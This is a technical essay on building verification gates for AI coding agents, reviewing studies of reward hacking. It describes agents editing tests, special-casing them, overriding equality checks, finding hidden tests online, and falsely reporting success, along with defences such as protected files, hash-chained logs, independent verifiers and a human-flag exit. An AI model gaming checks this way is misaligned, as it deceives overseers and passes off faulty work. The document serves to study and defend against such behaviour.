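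The running code may well have been correct, but the proof wasn't about that code, so it would remain valid even if the algorithm later acquired a bug. Held-out tests would pass as long as the algorithm worked, and a stronger specification wouldn't help because the function's definition would change with it. Ye and colleagues therefore ban this feature in the files where agents write their implementations, and a single use fails every specification in the run. A contract writer who needs the feature for speed would have to verify the attached code separately or treat it as unproved and test it.

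Vero counts a project as solved only if the agent proves every specification. When GPT-5.5 wrote both the code and the proofs, it proved 87.3% of the specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 projects. Specifications requiring the output to cover or account for all the relevant inputs were the hardest kind, failing 47.1% of the time across all agents. These specifications stop an empty or partial result from passing, but they would tend to be the first left unproved if a project needed only 90% of its proofs to pass.

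## Keeping the agent from changing the check or answering for it

Vero's grader can discard an agent's edits because it keeps a clean copy of every specification. Many other gates keep their scripts, schemas and settings in the same folder as the work, and an agent that can write to any of them may pass without meeting the contract. A contract writer therefore has to decide which files the agent may change and which of the values the gate reads may come from the agent.

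### What to protect

In the customer example, the agent needs to write only the clean file. The gate depends on several other things, and a change to any of them could let bad work through.

| What to protect | What a change could do |
|---|---|
| The rules in the gate's script | Tolerate repeated addresses |
| The schema | Make the email field optional |
| Reference data, including the original customer file | Remove customers from the input, so that a short clean file looks complete |
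| Test settings | Make the test program skip a check |
| The data that decides which cases run | Leave the gate with one easy sample file |
| The record of verdicts | Show a pass that the gate never gave |

The gate uses the original customer file to work out which customers to expect, so an agent that can edit that file can satisfy even the two-way condition by emptying both files. The file is easy to overlook because it looks like the agent's material rather than part of the gate. The data that decides which cases run is just as easy to overlook. The citation gate described earlier built its search pattern from a list of known reporters, so deleting a reporter from the list would hide every citation to it.

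Bhardwaj and colleagues divide the workspace, the folder of files an agent works in, before each run. The contract's author lists patterns for the protected files, such as everything in a tests folder, and the agent owns the rest. The patterns also cover files that don't exist yet, so the agent can't add a new settings file where the author has forbidden one. Because the author lists the patterns in advance, nobody has to decide after a failure whether the agent was allowed to touch a file.

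A list of forbidden files doesn't protect any file the author forgot to include. A list of the only files the agent may write is safer, because a forgotten file then blocks legitimate work and somebody notices. Such a list is easy to write for the deduplication step, which has one output, and harder for a coding step that may need to create dozens of files.

The agent should see the list of forbidden actions even when code enforces it. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that two of the seven programs that wrote their agents' prompts left it out. Agents using those two could lose an attempt by breaking a rule they hadn't been told about, unless the step had its own written prompt.

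Putting a validation step after the agent's step doesn't create this separation. If both steps are in one repository, a single change can alter the work and the rule used to judge it. Validators also often receive the agent's own account of what it did, so a persuasive agent can influence the verdict. Bhardwaj and colleagues require that the agent can't write the gate's code and that the gate must evaluate the work without the agent's account of it.

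### Six ways to protect a gate

| Scheme | What it stops | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the agent not to edit the tests | Edits by agents that comply | Agents that don't comply, and special-casing | Almost nothing |
| Read-only permissions | Edits to the listed files | Files missing from the list, and special-casing | The agent can't correct a bad test |
| Scanning for changes after each turn | Edits, deletions and forbidden new files, before the gate runs | Changes outside the scanned folder, and special-casing | Some delay, and false alarms when a tool rewrites a protected file |
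| Restoring clean copies before scoring | The effect of any edit to a restored file | Added files, unless the gate replaces the whole folder, and special-casing | The agent may have tested its work against its edited copies |
| Running the gate in a separate process | Agent code that changes the gate's calculations in memory | Edits to files that both processes can write, and special-casing | Slower tests, and results that must be plain data |
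| Hiding the tests | Edits to the tests, and code fitted to them | Tests that the agent finds elsewhere | Honest work can fail on details that the description omits |

Zhong and colleagues showed that banning edits to the tests does little by itself to prevent cheating. They tried four sets of instructions on the conflicting LiveCodeBench puzzles, and all four told agents not to modify the tests. The agents couldn't have done so anyway, because they received the tests as text. With the two loosest sets, GPT-5 and o3 still cheated on more than 85% of the puzzles, since the ban doesn't cover special-casing or the other methods.

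The strictest version, which the main experiment used, also told agents to stop if a test contradicted the description. With it, GPT-5's rate dropped to 1% and o3's to 33%. Instructions made less difference on the larger SWE-bench tasks, where a looser version raised GPT-5's rate on the conflicting tasks from 54% to 66% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%. A good instruction is easy to add, but it should cover what to do about a bad test as well as what not to change.

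Permissions prevent edits to protected files, and a scan detects edits afterwards. The scan should compare the contents of each protected file with a copy from before the run. If it took a new copy after every turn, a change it missed once would become the accepted version. Gabor and colleagues also used edit detection, but it can't catch an agent that hard-codes answers without touching a test file.

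A scan can also miss a change made after it finishes. If the agent leaves a program running in the background, that program could alter a file just before the gate reads it. The harness should stop the agent's programs before scanning, or run the gate on a clean copy that the agent can't reach. It is worth using both a scan and a clean copy, because the copy keeps the agent's edits from affecting the gate and the scan records that the agent tried to make them.

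### Full, read-only and hidden tests

Zhong and colleagues compared three levels of access to the tests on the impossible SWE-bench tasks. With full access, agents could read and edit the tests. With read-only access, they could read the tests, but the researchers undid any changes before scoring. In the third setting, agents could not see the tests.

Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to nearly zero, but agents also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Most of the few remaining passes came from code that allowed for a wider range of behavior in case the tests expected something unusual. Giving agents read-only access to the tests raised honest performance again and stopped them from passing by editing tests, but agents could still special-case the tests or override the comparison.

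The benefit of read-only access depends on how a model cheats. It worked especially well for Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly edited tests. Such edits made up more than 79% of the Claude models' cheats on the conflicting tasks, so preventing them would reduce Opus 4.1's cheating rate on those tasks from 50% to about 11% at most. GPT-5 used each of the three other methods in more than 14% of its cheats, so it would still cheat on at least 23% of the tasks. The 11% and 23% figures are estimates based on the mix of methods, and assume that no agent switches to another method when it can't edit tests.

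An honest agent can fail hidden tests by making a reasonable choice that the tests don't allow. OpenAI gives an example when explaining why it no longer uses SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench. The task is to make pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python code, read type hints. The tests import a function by a name that the description never mentions, and many valid solutions fail at that import, before the tests check their behavior. Anyone who hides tests therefore has to include in the contract every name and format the tests rely on.

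Hiding the check also works only if the agent can't get the answers elsewhere. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, describes agents that looked up a published fix online or recovered it from the project's history. One agent found a public page with the hidden tests, and another obtained the test files and hard-coded the expected text. A company's own contract is less likely to have public copies, but the gate's files should still be on a machine the agent can't read.

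For most steps, the best compromise is to hide some tests and let the agent read the others, so it can learn the required format and correct honest mistakes.

### Four workers that claimed success

Bhardwaj and colleagues tried four adversarial workers on their engine. Each claimed success without earning it, and none got its step marked as done.

One worker said it had finished but had changed nothing. The engine ignores such claims, so the gate still ran and rejected the work, and the loop tried again. Another worker edited the gate's code, and the scan stopped the run before the gate returned a result. A third added or changed a settings file that affects which tests run. The scan needs a separate rule for such files, because the worker can use them to pass without altering the gate's code.

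The last worker deleted its own output file. Write protection doesn't help, because the worker owns that file and is allowed to change it. The contract rejects the deletion only if it requires the file to exist.

The engine's designers had anticipated these four attacks, so the result shows that the defences work as designed, not how often a real agent would get through. The design also assumes that an agent can't write outside the workspace, and another of the team's experiments showed that this can be false. A commercial agent put its work in its own folder and reported that it had created and verified the file. The gate found nothing new in the workspace and rejected all four of its attempts. This agent did no damage, but a scan of the workspace would also have missed a harmful change elsewhere. The assumption holds only if the operating system confines the agent.

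### What a chained record of verdicts proves

If the mailing step starts whenever deduplication is logged as passed, an agent that can write to the log can start the mailing without passing the check. Bhardwaj and colleagues' engine adds a hash of the previous row to each row of the log, which makes changes to the log detectable.

Suppose the deduplication step fails three times, and the log has three rows marked "rejected". If someone changes row 1 to "passed", its hash no longer matches the one stored in row 2. To hide the change, they would have to update the hash stored in row 2, which changes row 2's own hash, and then update the hash stored in row 3.

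Row 3 holds the final verdict, so it is the most tempting row to edit, but there is no later row to expose a change. The calculation also uses no secret, so anyone who can rewrite the whole log can produce a false but consistent one. If someone deletes row 3, the remaining two rows still match, and only a separate record of the expected number of rows would reveal the deletion.

The solution is to copy the hash of the last row to somewhere the agent can't write. A copy in an operator's terminal is weak evidence, one in a build log that only accepts additions is better, and a signed copy from an independent service is better still. The team's verification program reports separately whether the rows match each other, whether the last hash matches the outside copy, and whether the log accounts for every attempt. It returns a failure if it can't run a check, so a log with no hashes doesn't count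 as verified.

An intact chain doesn't show that the gate was right. The chain would have been intact even for the empty ledger that passed a vacuous gate. The rows can also contain account names and fragments of test data, which is a privacy risk. The engine must remove these before calculating the hashes, because deleting them later breaks the chain.

The engine didn't write the chain for four releases, even though the team had already proved a theorem about it. Bhardwaj and colleagues now recommend asking, for every declared limit, which test would fail if someone deleted the code that enforces it. A contract writer can apply this to protected files by changing each one and confirming that the run stops.

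### Checks that the agent can answer itself

Even when every file is protected, the gate may still rely on an answer the agent supplies. Bhardwaj and colleagues write a check as Q(f(s)), where s is the thing being checked, f extracts a value from it, and Q is the rule applied to that value. The check is self-attested if s can control the value of f(s) whether or not s has the property that Q describes.

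The gate's f read the line "duplicates remaining: 0" from the agent's summary. The repair has to replace f with a function that counts the duplicates in the clean file. A stricter Q would not be enough, because the agent could write whatever number Q required.

Self-attestation can be hard to notice in code. Each row in the engine's log named the gate that gave the verdict. According to the documentation for the function that supplied this name, the engine derived the name and the gate never provided it, but the function's first line read it from the gate. A custom gate could have recorded its verdict under a standard gate's name, and the hash chain would have preserved the false name. The team fixed this by passing the function the name the engine had already used to select the gate.

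Checking who sent a report doesn't solve the problem either. DeepSeek's harness verifies that a party reporting completion is authorized to do so, but Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that it still relies on a self-report.

The most reliable remedy is for the harness to compute the value. It can count the records, measure the running time with its own clock and list the files that exist.

When the gate has to run the agent's code, the two should run in separate processes and exchange plain data, such as text or numbers. In ImpossibleBench, GPT-5 wrote an error code that equalled any string, which worked because Python uses an object's own code to compare it. If the agent's program had to print the error code as text, the gate would receive an ordinary string, which can't equal two different strings.

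Starting a new process for every test also clears anything the program kept in memory. The program could still save data to a file, so each test needs a clean folder too. These measures suit programs with simple inputs and outputs, but they are awkward for a library whose users work with its objects directly, since text can't represent everything an object does.

If the gate and the agent's code must share a process, the gate should use comparisons that the agent's code can't redefine. The safe version of the engine's rule against empty explanations trims the text with the language's built-in function and checks the object's actual type instead of the type it reports.

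Bhardwaj and colleagues' mutants couldn't have revealed the faults in the explanation rule or the gate names, because the mutants altered the agent's output and the faults were in the code that read it. Two commercial coding agents that hadn't written the engine found these faults in separate audits, though they may have missed others. A simple test is to give the gate bad work with a perfect report. If the gate passes the work, at least one check depends on the report.

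### Stand-ins that always say yes

Tests often replace a slow or expensive component with a stand-in, or mock. For example, a test of the mailing step might use a fake mail server to avoid emailing real customers. If the fake accepts every address, the test can't show what happens when a real server refuses one. Programmers call a test over-mocked when it replaces so much of the system that it mostly checks the replacements.

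The same audit of Bhardwaj and colleagues' engine found a case of this. A launcher installed software into whichever copy of Python it found, which many operating systems forbid. The test used a fake Python that reported success for every installation, so it passed even though the launcher failed on those systems. The team then wrote seven test cases for where the launcher should install the software, and five failed on the old version. The original test still passed because it checked only that the launcher requested the right version number.

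One case doesn't show how common this is, but the risk is clear when an agent writes the code, the test and the stand-in for a real component. The agent then controls the response its code receives, so it is vouching for its own work. The stand-in should reject whatever the real component rejects, and someone other than the agent should supply it. Running a few tests against the real component will show whether the stand-in is too permissive.

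### When agent-written tests count as evidence

*Who Verifies the Builder?* describes three ways a coding agent's own tests can mislead. The agent can fit its code to the tests, or it can misread the contract and put the same mistake in both the code and the tests. It can also write correct code but leave part of it untested, so a later change can break that part without any test failing.

Human authors make the second mistake too. Bhardwaj and colleagues had a rule that the time reserved for winding down a run must be less than half the total limit. Their code allowed exactly half, and their test for a 60-second limit expected a reserve of 30 seconds, because they had written the test from the code instead of the rule. A reviewer found the error by checking the rule itself for many limits.

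*Who Verifies the Builder?* proposes that the tests a builder agent writes for its own code should never count by themselves as evidence that the code is ready for release. A separate verifier agent should work in a fresh context, without the builder's conversation, reasoning or tests. The verifier first writes tests from the specification and the program's public interface, and nobody may change those tests once the verifier has seen the code. It can then read the code and add more tests, but it may not repair anything.

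The builder must not start, configure or stop the verifier, and the verifier must have no stake in the builder's success. A person approves the list of what the tests must show and later decides whether the evidence is good enough for release.

When a test fails, the builder receives the failing input and an explanation, but not the test. Since this reveals one hidden input, the gate should test the repair on a new input of the same kind.

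The researchers tested this arrangement on three small Python services: one for documents and payments, one for room booking, and one for equipment loans. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built each service five times. The researchers measured how many of 46 deliberately inserted faults each set of tests detected.

| Who wrote the tests, and from what | Faults detected |
|---|---|
| The builder | 85.1% |
| The same model in a fresh context, from the specification | 90.6% |
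| The same model in a fresh context, from the specification and the code | 93.7% |
| The same model in a fresh context, from the specification and then the code | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.5, from the specification and then the code | 85.1% |

The main comparison was between the builder's tests and a fresh verifier that saw the specification first. The verifier detected 11 faults more often than the tests did, one less often, and 34 equally often. Two of the faults in the payments service linked data to a single login session instead of to the user. The builder's code handled this correctly, but its tests never checked it and missed both faults in all five runs. The fresh verifier caught them six times out of ten. On the loans service, the verifier and the builder's tests did equally well.

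This is good evidence that a fresh context helps a verifier test what the builder overlooked. It is weaker evidence about dishonest builders, since Claude Sonnet 5.5 produced correct programs in all 15 runs and had no strong reason to cheat in the study. The builder's tests also caught most of the inserted faults, so they are useful during development even if developers shouldn't rely on them to approve a release.

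Writing tests from the specification also exposed gaps in it. In 91% of runs, this stage raised at least one open question, such as whether a payment key could be empty. A contract writer who gets such questions before the work begins can settle them then and avoid later disputes about a failing test.

Independent tests can be wrong too. When used without review, the best verifier's tests blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 runs. Most of the tests responsible were sound, but the researchers' harness ran them without the inputs they needed and counted the resulting errors as failures. With the harness fixed, the tests still blocked eight correct programs, even though only 0.7% of the tests were wrong, because a single wrong test is enough to block a program. If each test has a 0.7% chance of being wrong, a suite of 100 has about a 50% chance of containing at least one wrong test. A person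 should therefore review tests that the builder disputes.

### Whether another model helps

A fresh context doesn't remove a blind spot that comes from the model. If a model tends to overlook capital letters in email addresses, it may do so in both the deduplication code and the tests. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite related work in which two copies of one model worked on missions in sequence. When either copy failed a mission, both failed 90% of the time. Changing the model weakened this link, but changing only the vendor did not.

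The 90% figure probably overstates how much the copies' blind spots overlap. Some missions are hard for any model, and a bad result from the first copy can cause the second to fail. The figure also concerns two agents doing work, and the link may be weaker between an agent and a gate already written as code.

In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, switching to a verifier from another provider didn't help. GPT-5.5 detected 13 of the faults less often than the fresh Claude verifier did, and none more often. This is consistent with the finding about shared failures, because a model can make different mistakes and still find fewer faults overall. The study compared only one pair of models, so the difference may come from GPT-5.5's ability at this task rather than its provider.

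For a contract writer, a fresh context is the better-supported measure. Adding a second model's tests to the first's can still catch extra faults, but it also adds more wrong tests to review. Bhardwaj and colleagues also suggest recording which model wrote each gate and flagging cases where that model also does the work, as an organization would flag a conflict of interest. To test whether the flag is justified, they propose having one model produce faulty work and comparing how much of it gets past gates written by that model and by another.

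## Changing or disputing a contract that is wrong

Preventing an agent from changing a contract also preserves any mistakes in it. Ye and colleagues reviewed every specification in Vero by hand, yet agents later helped expose 38 faulty ones in nine of the 43 projects. A correct contract can also become outdated, as when the company learns that two people in one household share an email address. If nobody can change the contract, honest work will fail to satisfy it, and an agent that keeps trying may start to game it.

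Agents usually notice such faults. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) gave agents 20 small Python tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicted the written specification. In 97% of the 467 runs where the agent cheated, it recognized the conflict in its reasoning, but only 30% of the final reports explained it clearly. Someone could have corrected the test if the agents had reported the conflict clearly. A contract therefore needs a procedure for changing it and a way for the agent to dispute it.

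### An approval rule for changes

The strength order can decide which changes need a person. A change from (P, Q) to (P′, Q′) can take effect automatically if someone or something has shown that:

1. The new contract is at least as strong as the old one.
2. For every input that P′ allows, at least one output meets Q′.

All other changes go to a person or another authorized party, such as the owner of the step that uses the output. The agent may propose a change but may never approve a change to a contract used to judge its own work.

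The first condition ensures that no later step loses a guarantee. The second is necessary because a Q′ that no output can meet implies everything, so even a rule that the clean file must be both empty and non-empty would meet the first condition. If a correct solution passes the new gate on varied inputs, that is good evidence that the second condition holds, though only a proof covers every input.

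Any repair of an impossible contract is therefore a weakening, so the rule never approves one automatically. This is right, because somebody has to choose which conflicting requirement to give up or which inputs to exclude.

The rule protects later steps but not the agent, which may be unable to produce a valid output within its budget even if one exists. A team may want to finish current runs under the old version of the contract.

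The idea comes from object-oriented programming. Liskov and Wing (1994), in *A Behavioral Notion of Subtyping*, required that anything provable about objects of an old type also be true of objects of the new type, so that a program can safely use the new objects in place of the old. For each operation, this requirement leads to much the same condition as the strength order.

They also required the new type to respect any limits on how an object changes over time. If a type's sets can only grow, a version that deletes members doesn't qualify. The same applies to a company's list of unsubscribed customers. If the contract describes only the list's format, a new version of the step that updates the list can drop names, and the mailing step will then send mail to people who opted out. The contract needs a condition that compares the list before and after the update.

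### When two steps share a schema

Suppose the deduplication and mailing steps use the same schema for the clean file, and someone proposes making the email field optional. The change would weaken the deduplication step's contract by letting that step output records without an email address. It would also strengthen the mailing step's contract by requiring that step to accept those records, so the work of handling missing addresses would move from the deduplication step to the mailing step.

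Tightening the schema has the opposite effect. Any change to which files a shared schema accepts therefore weakens at least one of the two contracts, so under the rule it goes to a person.

Teams can avoid some of these approvals by keeping two schemas, one for the files the deduplication step may produce and one for the files the mailing step accepts. A program then checks that the second schema allows every file the first allows. The table shows how the approval rule applies to the deduplication step when its input and output have separate schemas.

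| Proposed change | Effect on the step's contract | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Input records may lack an email address | Stronger | Automatic, if every such file has a valid output |
| Input records must include a region | Weaker | A person |
| Output records may lack an email address | Weaker | A person |
| The output must hold at least one record | Stronger, but impossible when the customer file is empty | A person |
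| Output records must include a region, and the old schema allowed extra fields | Stronger | Automatic, if the step can always supply a region |
| Output records must include a region, and the old schema banned extra fields | Neither stronger nor weaker | A person |

The last two rows differ because a schema that banned extra fields would have rejected every record with a region. The mailing step may rely on that ban, for example by treating an unknown field as an error.

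With separate schemas, the team can make the email field optional in a safe order. It first widens what the mailing step accepts, which may need no approval, and then asks a person to approve the looser output schema. That approval still matters even though the two schemas are compatible, because the mailing step might "accept" a record without an address by skipping it. Every check would then pass, but the customer would get no email.

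### When a program can't compare the two versions

A program can compare simple schemas that list required fields, allowed values or number ranges, and automatic solvers can compare many conditions that involve arithmetic. But many gates are ordinary scripts, and Rice's theorem implies that no program can decide, for every pair of scripts, whether one accepts only what the other accepts. Conditions that a model judges, such as "the email is polite", are even harder to compare because they have no exact definition. Replacing the judge with a newer model can change what such a contract accepts, even if its text stays the same.

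Running the old and new gates on stored outputs is a partial check on a change. If the new gate accepts an output that the old one refused for the same valid input, the change is not a strengthening. Even if it accepts no such output, the change may still let through kinds of bad work that nobody stored. The test can therefore be used to flag a change for human review, but shouldn't be used to approve one. It also gives the reviewer a concrete example, such as a file with 600 repeated addresses that would now pass, which is easier to judge than an edit to a script.

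### Giving the agent a way to stop

The agents in ImpossibleBench had instructions to stop at a flawed test but no way to end the run. In a further experiment, Zhong and colleagues let agents that found an error in the task end the run immediately by submitting the text `flag_for_human_intervention`.

On the conflicting tasks, this option reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. It had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1, possibly because Opus 4.1 mostly edited tests, and an agent that thinks it has corrected a test may see nothing left to flag. The option slightly reduced performance on the original, solvable tasks.

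The wording of the instructions also matters. The strict instructions cut cheating on the conflicting LiveCodeBench puzzles from above 85% to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. They also asked agents to explain what was wrong with a flawed test. They made no statistically significant difference to performance on the original puzzles.

Inviting a model to report problems doesn't always stop it from gaming the task. One prompt asked Claude Opus 4.5 to say if the task was infeasible or a test was incorrect, and not to hard-code answers. The model still gamed impossible tasks 35% of the time, according to Anthropic's system card, which Barnes cites on the forum LessWrong.

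### Results for newer models

Ozer and Nti told agents to follow the specification and not to change the tests, and said the task would be accepted when all tests passed. They didn't say whether the specification or the tests took priority. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 runs and reported the faulty test in 238 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of its runs, and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated in all 120.

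The Claude result doesn't extend to all coding tasks. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) found that Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 21.7% of impossible LiveCodeBench tasks. A sentence telling it not to special-case tests reduced its cheats from 22 to 1 on a set of 60. Ozer and Nti used much simpler tasks, such as checking whether a text is a palindrome, which probably made the contradiction easier to recognize and report.

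Ozer and Nti then added an instruction with two parts. In the first, they gave the specification priority and told agents to leave a contradictory test failing and explain the conflict. In the second, they told agents that reporting a conflict was an acceptable outcome. None of the seven models cheated in any of the 280 runs, and in 279 runs the agent left the test failing and reported the conflict. Ozer and Nti added this experiment after seeing their earlier results. They didn't test the two parts separately, so we don't know which one mattered more.

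The instruction is easy to include, but it probably won't work this well everywhere. In ImpossibleBench, changing the instructions had a much smaller effect on whole repositories than on single functions. Vaid's agents had explicit permission to abort, but most still copied a teammate's cheat when the record showed that it had been accepted. An instruction to always put the specification first can also lead an agent to follow an outdated specification over a correct test. The report lets a person find out which one is wrong.

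### Looking for a conflict before the agent starts

Biyani and Dvijotham built SpecGuard to find these conflicts before a coding agent receives the task. One of their examples concerns Django's format for years, which should always have four digits. The altered test expects the year 1 to appear as "001" instead of "0001". SpecGuard checks the task in four steps:

1. A model reads the task description and the existing code, but not the tests. It writes a small Lean program that describes the intended behavior. Here, the program adds zeros until the year has four digits.
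2. In a separate step, a model translates the tests into Lean without judging them. The altered test becomes a demand for "001".
3. A model writes a connector, which gives the test's input to the program from step 1 and compares the results.
4. Lean computes that "0001" and "001" differ, and records this as a proof.

Hiding the tests in step 1 matters because a specification based on a faulty test could repeat the test's mistake. If SpecGuard can't connect a test to the specification, it should return "inconclusive".

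On the 349 altered SWE-bench tasks, Claude Fable 5 had the highest detection rate, at 72.8%, and GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest share of tasks with a proof, at 51.1%. Detections without a completed proof rest on running the Lean specification. Biyani and Dvijotham also compared SpecGuard with a judge that took the majority of five model verdicts, using GPT-5.6 Sol for both.

| Result | SpecGuard | Model judge |
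|---|---|---|
| Altered task, conflict found | 57.0% | 60.2% |
| Altered task, wrongly cleared | 8.1% | 39.8% |
| Altered task, inconclusive | 34.9% | 0% |
| Original task, false alarm | 6.0% | 2.3% |

SpecGuard wrongly cleared far fewer tasks than the judge, but mainly because it left many undecided. If a team lets undecided tasks go ahead, 43% of the altered tasks reach the agent, compared with 39.8% under the judge. If the team holds undecided tasks back, only about 8% of the altered tasks get through, but the team also holds back about 24% of the original tasks.

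False alarms make up a larger share of conflict verdicts when few tasks are faulty. Suppose 50 of 1,000 tasks contain a conflict. At the rates in the table, SpecGuard would find about 29 of them and raise 57 false alarms, so two-thirds of its conflict verdicts would be wrong. The judge would find 30 and raise 22 false alarms, but it would clear 20 faulty tasks, while SpecGuard would clear four. SpecGuard costs an average of $0.26 per task, and the judge costs $0.84. A team could use SpecGuard to choose which contracts a person should read, but shouldn't let it reject contracts.

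SpecGuard may be more useful for reviewing a proposed change, because both versions of the test are then available. When GPT-5.6 Sol received both versions without labels showing which was the original, it detected 73.9% of conflicts and proved 67.0%. The other three models detected 84% to 89%.

Biyani and Dvijotham also collected 22 real, human-checked conflicts from recent GitHub projects. SpecGuard flagged nine as conflicts, eight of them with proofs, wrongly cleared one, and was inconclusive on the other twelve. The method can therefore work on real mistakes, but the set contained no sound tasks, so it can't be used to estimate the false-alarm rate on real projects.

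### What SpecGuard's proof leaves unproved

The proof shows only that the Lean specification and the Lean version of the tests are inconsistent. Either one could still differ from the original text, and the connector could have compared them incorrectly. The connector caused 69% of the 99 wrong verdicts the researchers examined, and Lean's proof checking caused none.

A person with Lean experience reviewed 60 proofs of conflict and judged 52 faithful to the task, two weak and six spurious. In one case, from the plotting library Matplotlib, the altered test expected an error where the description called for none. The verdict was correct, but the connector returned "false" without checking what the test required, so it would have "proved" a conflict with any test, including a correct one. A contract writer could catch this kind of vacuous check by also running the connector on a test known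 to be correct.

Some proofs also go beyond what the description supports. On the 51 tasks whose descriptions don't cover the altered test, the right verdict was "inconclusive", but GPT-5.6 Sol produced proofs of conflict in 32% of runs. Such proofs can arise because the Lean specification has to give one definite result, even where the description allows several. They make up about 9% of the model's proofs, and the benchmark counts them as successes because the researchers had altered the tests.

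SpecGuard assumes that the description is right. A faithful proof shows that the description and the tests can't both be met, so someone still has to decide which to change.

### Letting the agent prove that a contract is impossible

Vero lets the agent itself make the case against a specification. Each specification is a condition on any possible implementation, not just on the program the agent delivers. This allows an agent to state and prove in Lean that no implementation can satisfy it. Ye and colleagues accept three kinds of proof:

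- The reference program, which the agent must verify in some tasks, fails at least one specification.
- No program can satisfy a particular specification.
- No program can satisfy a group of specifications together, although each is possible by itself.

The third kind exposed a mistake in a project that decodes Base64, a way of writing binary data as text. One specification required the decoder to treat "=" as padding. Another required it to reject certain ranges of characters, one of which included "=". Both had passed human review. GPT-5.5 proved that they conflict, and the researchers excluded "=" from the range.

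A valid proof didn't show how to repair the contract, so the researchers compared each disputed specification with the original project to decide what it should have required. Of the 38 faulty specifications, 18 came from mistranslated definitions and 17 lacked a condition on when they should apply.

Seven of the 17 were in a project about bitmasks, which are rows of ones and zeros. In three of these, combining two masks was supposed to preserve the length of the first, but it doesn't if the second is shorter. The repair added a precondition that the lengths be equal. This weakens the contract under the strength order, so the approval rule would rightly have sent the change to a person.

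The other four compared the number of ones in a mask with a limit, and failed when that number was too large for a 64-bit value. The researchers' first repair still failed for extremely long masks, and a second AI agent rejected it. The researchers then added a condition that the number must fit in a 64-bit value, and proved that all seven repaired specifications hold for the reference program. Such a proof is a useful last step for any repair, because a new contract can still be impossible to satisfy even if the old counterexample no longer works.

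Vero's audit route can't show that a specification is complete or expresses what people want. It is also one-sided, because an agent has a reason to dispute a contract that is too strict to satisfy but no reason to report one that is too loose. Finding loose contracts still requires testing them with mutants and other deliberately bad work.

### Making the exit harder to misuse

An agent can use an exit to avoid hard work. An agent that declared every task impossible would never cheat on ImpossibleBench, so a low cheating rate doesn't show that the exit works well. Suppose 50 of 1,000 contracts are faulty, and an agent flags 90% of the faulty ones and 5% of the sound ones. A reviewer would receive 45 valid reports and about 48 false ones. A reviewer who gets used to false reports may dismiss the valid ones too.

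Requiring evidence makes a false report harder to produce and a valid one easier to confirm.

| Evidence from the agent | How to check it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A proof that no output can meet the contract | Run the proof checker | Whether the formal contract matches the intended one |
| One input for which two tests demand different results | Compare the two tests | Which test is wrong |
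| A test and the sentence in the description that it contradicts | Have a person read both | Whether the description is out of date |
| A list of failed attempts | Read the log | Whether the task is impossible or only hard |

Always requiring a proof would be too strict, because an agent can often see a contradiction that it can't formalize. Even SpecGuard, which was built for this purpose, produced proofs for only about half of the altered tasks. A reasonable rule is to accept any of the first three kinds of evidence and treat the fourth as an ordinary failure. If the evidence doesn't hold up, the harness can return the agent to the task with its remaining attempts.

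A supported report that the contract is wrong should end the run with its own status, neither pass nor fail, and the next step should not begin. If the report counted as a pass, agents could use it to avoid meeting the contract, and if it counted against them as a failure, they would again have a reason to game the contract. The team can measure both false and missed reports by occasionally giving agents tasks with a known solution, where any report is false, and tasks with a deliberately altered test, where the agent should report the problem.

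### Preventing one correction from becoming a habit

Permission to correct one contract can affect how an agent treats the next. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had agents repair ten outdated tests and keep notes for later sessions. Updating these tests was legitimate because the code was correct and read-only, and the project history showed that its developers had changed the behavior on purpose. In their notes, the agents often generalized this into a rule to update the test whenever it disagreed with the code.

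The researchers then gave the notes to the same models in new sessions. On ImpossibleBench's conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 cheated 29% of the time without notes and 74% with them, while Claude Fable 5's rate barely changed. In another set of tasks, the tests were correct and the read-only code was broken. For example, a function returned a retention period of 0 days for certain records instead of 3,650. Agents with notes weakened the tests so that the tests no longer caught such faults.

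An approval should therefore cover one change to one version of a contract, and its record should include the evidence that justified it. More careful notes may not be enough, because in separate experiments by Liang and colleagues on skipping confirmation, agents applied permission too broadly even when they had the full transcript of the original conversation. It is safer to store approvals with the contract rather than in the agent's memory.
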